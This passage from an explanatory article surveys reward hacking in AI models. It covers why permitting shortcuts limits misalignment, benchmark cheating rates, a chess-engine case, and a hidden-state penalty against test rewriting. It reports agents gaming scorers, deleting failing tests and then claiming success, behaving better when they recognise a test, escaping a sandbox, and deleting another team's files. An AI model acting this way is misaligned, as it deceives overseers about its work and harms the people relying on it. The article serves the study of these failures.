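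Another remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which reduced the misalignment. According to The Decoder, strict instructions not to hack made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

### Why permission changes the lesson

The result seems odd because the model can take the same shortcut and earn the same reward under either instruction. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, suggests that a model treats its training as evidence about what role it is playing, so taking a forbidden shortcut implies a very different role from taking a permitted one.

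Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is 90% likely to be playing an obedient character and 10% likely to be playing a rule-breaker. If the instructions forbid the shortcut, the obedient character takes it 1% of the time and the rule-breaker 50%. A single shortcut then raises the probability of the rule-breaker from 10% to about 85%. If the instructions allow the shortcut, both characters might take it half the time, so the probability stays at 10%. People reason in much the same way about poker, where a bluff is weak evidence about a player's honesty because the rules allow it.

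A simpler explanation also fits. Training changes a model until the rewarded behaviour becomes likely. Little has to change if the instructions already make the shortcut likely, but if they forbid it, training has to weaken the model's tendency to follow instructions, which the model relies on everywhere else. Under both explanations, strict prohibitions should backfire when the model cheats anyway and still gets its reward.

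Permitting reward hacking limits the damage it does but doesn't prevent it. The model still practices the shortcut, and the intended task still goes undone. Developers who know about a shortcut would do better to close it. Permission is most useful for shortcuts they haven't found, but then they have to permit cheating in general terms, and the model may treat an ordinary user's loosely worded request as permission too.

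### How often the models of late 2026 cheat

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) and reported similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It concluded that the problem was not confined to one model or developer. On one set of research tasks, METR found the cheating by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. Lenat's team caught H59 in the same way. This method can miss hacks that raise the score only slightly.

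A year later, cheating was still common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

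In the TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 6), Cawley (2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures appear to come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

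| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, though the older Claude Opus 5 did worse than some of Google's models. Only the large differences are convincing. If each scenario ran five times, each model had 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% represents a single run. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers nearly the whole range between GPT-6.2 Sol's rate and Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

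How often a model cheats depends heavily on the scenario. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, but on another benchmark, still in progress, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). A very low rate on one benchmark also doesn't mean that a developer has solved the problem. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where 13 models had chances to skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with functions used in grading.

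A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In one scenario that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also lied about some of its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one scenario. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, that test will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

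Records of real work avoid that problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent assigned to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the tests. These figures aren't directly comparable with benchmark rates, because benchmarks deliberately offer opportunities to cheat and many ordinary sessions offer none.

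In a 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and it suspects this is partly due to updated training environments. It also admits that its checks before release failed to reveal how severe the misalignment was, and it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce in training.

### A chess engine and an unclear instruction

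Every cheating rate depends on what someone decides to count as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, questioned that decision in a chess test of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's table. Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. It also had access to a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people do. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message.

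Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition, which was that the model should rely on its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it, left the engine alone in all five games, and lost them all. Hoang next tried 41 other wordings three times each, and tested the most promising in ten new games.

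| Change to the instructions | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---:|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| A full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| A linked file reading "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| A linked file reading "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Five games are too few to establish that the true rate is near zero, since a model that used the engine in 45% of games would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. But the results do show that the definition made a large difference. Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence than it first appeared that Astra knowingly broke a rule. Developers train such models to use tools, and a model could treat its tools as part of its ability.

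Some evidence points the other way. The instructions listed the software available for the game, and the opponent's engine wasn't on the list. In a smaller experiment, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, ten agents first received a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention engines. None of them used the engine, compared with three of ten agents without the agreement. So Astra may be able to work out what the tester wants from a general principle. The groups are too small to be sure. Even if the agreement had no effect, all three agents that used the engine would be in the group without it about one time in ten.

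A game won by an engine doesn't measure how well Astra plays chess, so it counts as reward hacking whatever Astra understood. Whether Astra was dishonest, however, depends on what it understood. If a student uses a calculator in a mental arithmetic test, the mark is worthless, but the student has cheated only if they knew the rule. The US standards agency NIST similarly notes that loopholes can stop an evaluation from measuring what it is meant to measure.

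Giving Astra a clearer instruction doesn't fully show how it understood the original one. It may have misread the original, or it may have understood it but obey only explicit rules. A tester could ask the model in a separate session whether the original instructions allow the engine. If it consistently answered no but still used the engine during games, ambiguity would be a poor explanation. The tester could also ask after the game which program chose the moves, which is better than asking whether the model cheated because a model that thought the engine was allowed could honestly answer no.

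Brendan Long, a reader, objected to Hoang's argument on the grounds that a researcher can try dozens of wordings and see which one works, but someone who gives an agent a real job needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. Long's objection is right about safety, even if Hoang is right about blame, because an agent that deletes another team's files when nobody told it not to does the same damage as one that ignores an instruction.

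### Editing the reward and passing a test dishonestly

Astra's engine won by making strong moves, without altering the score, the rules or the record of the game. Using an engine is a dishonest or mistaken way to pass a test of chess ability, but it isn't wireheading, because Astra never interfered with the process that turned a win into a point.

Gray Swan's rates combine several kinds of cheating, which Faisal lists as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space did free it, but by deleting a file that another team was using. Only tampering with the scorer resembles wireheading, so a model's overall rate doesn't show how often it would tamper with a reward.

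An agent that fools the scorer in a benchmark gets a high mark, but the mark usually doesn't change the agent. During training, the same trick produces a reward that makes the agent more likely to repeat the trick, as the current did for Olds's rats. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied models that rewrote the tests that produced their training reward, which is the clearest match to self-stimulation in this group of studies.

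| Evidence | What the model acted on | Did training reward it for this? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 study | Its reward function | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | The grading of its code | Yes |
| Wu and Tang | The tests that produced its reward | Yes |
| Gray Swan | Sometimes the scorer, sometimes the task itself | No, these were tests |
| Hoang | The choice of chess moves | No, this was a test |
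| Zhang | Often its reports to people | No, this was ordinary use |

Little of this is wireheading in the strict sense, and in the cases that fit best, the researchers supplied the opportunity or the hints. The 2024 model edited its reward function but got no reward for doing so. The late-2026 evidence mostly concerns dishonest or careless ways to finish a task. Counting how often a model cheats also doesn't establish whether it is seeking reward. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" only for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

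### Penalising the shortcut inside the model

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. The models also had permission to rewrite the tests, though the instructions never suggested doing so.

For about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own code failed the new tests. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, mostly without success. After about step 25, they again rewrote the tests, replacing them with code that checked nothing. When Wu and Tang gave them easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, went back to cheating. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. So models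 may cheat mainly because they get too little reward for solving problems honestly.

Wu and Tang looked for signs of cheating in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters, in which one sentence described an illegitimate shortcut and the other was as similar as possible without it. They averaged the differences between the hidden states for 60 pairs and kept 20 pairs for checking:

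shortcut direction d = average of (h with shortcut − h without)

shortcut score = h · d

The score is high when a hidden state points in the same direction as d. A randomly chosen cheating attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time, compared with 51 to 57% when the score used directions for wordiness, formality and coding style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely than d did. Wu and Tang take this to suggest that the models represent cheating more as a shortcut than as a plan to deceive.

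They then built the score into training. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In one version, Wu and Tang first subtract a penalty:

new reward = reward − α × max(z, 0)

Here z is how many standard deviations an attempt's shortcut score is above the group's average, and α is 2. Attempts with below-average scores get no bonus, so a model can't earn extra reward by pushing its score as low as possible.

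Suppose one of eight attempts rewrites the tests and earns 3.5, while the other seven compile but fail and earn 0.5. If those seven all have the same shortcut score, z for the cheating attempt is about 2.6 and its reward falls to about −1.8, so training favours the seven honest attempts. If four of the eight cheat, each has a z of only 1 and a reward of 1.5, so cheating still earns more. Because the penalty is relative to the group, on these simplified assumptions it works best before cheating becomes common.

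In Wu and Tang's experiments, the penalty suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's hidden states while it wrote its answers. They also found that ordinary training barely changed the direction, whether or not the model had the chance to cheat, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty. Once the penalty is part of the reward, training favours any form of cheating that the score fails to detect. The same pressure would make a detector of deceptive thoughts less reliable.

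Wu and Tang note that it is generally simpler to remove the model's permission to edit the tests. Their method would be more useful for an agent whose job includes editing tests, since removing that permission would stop it from doing its job.
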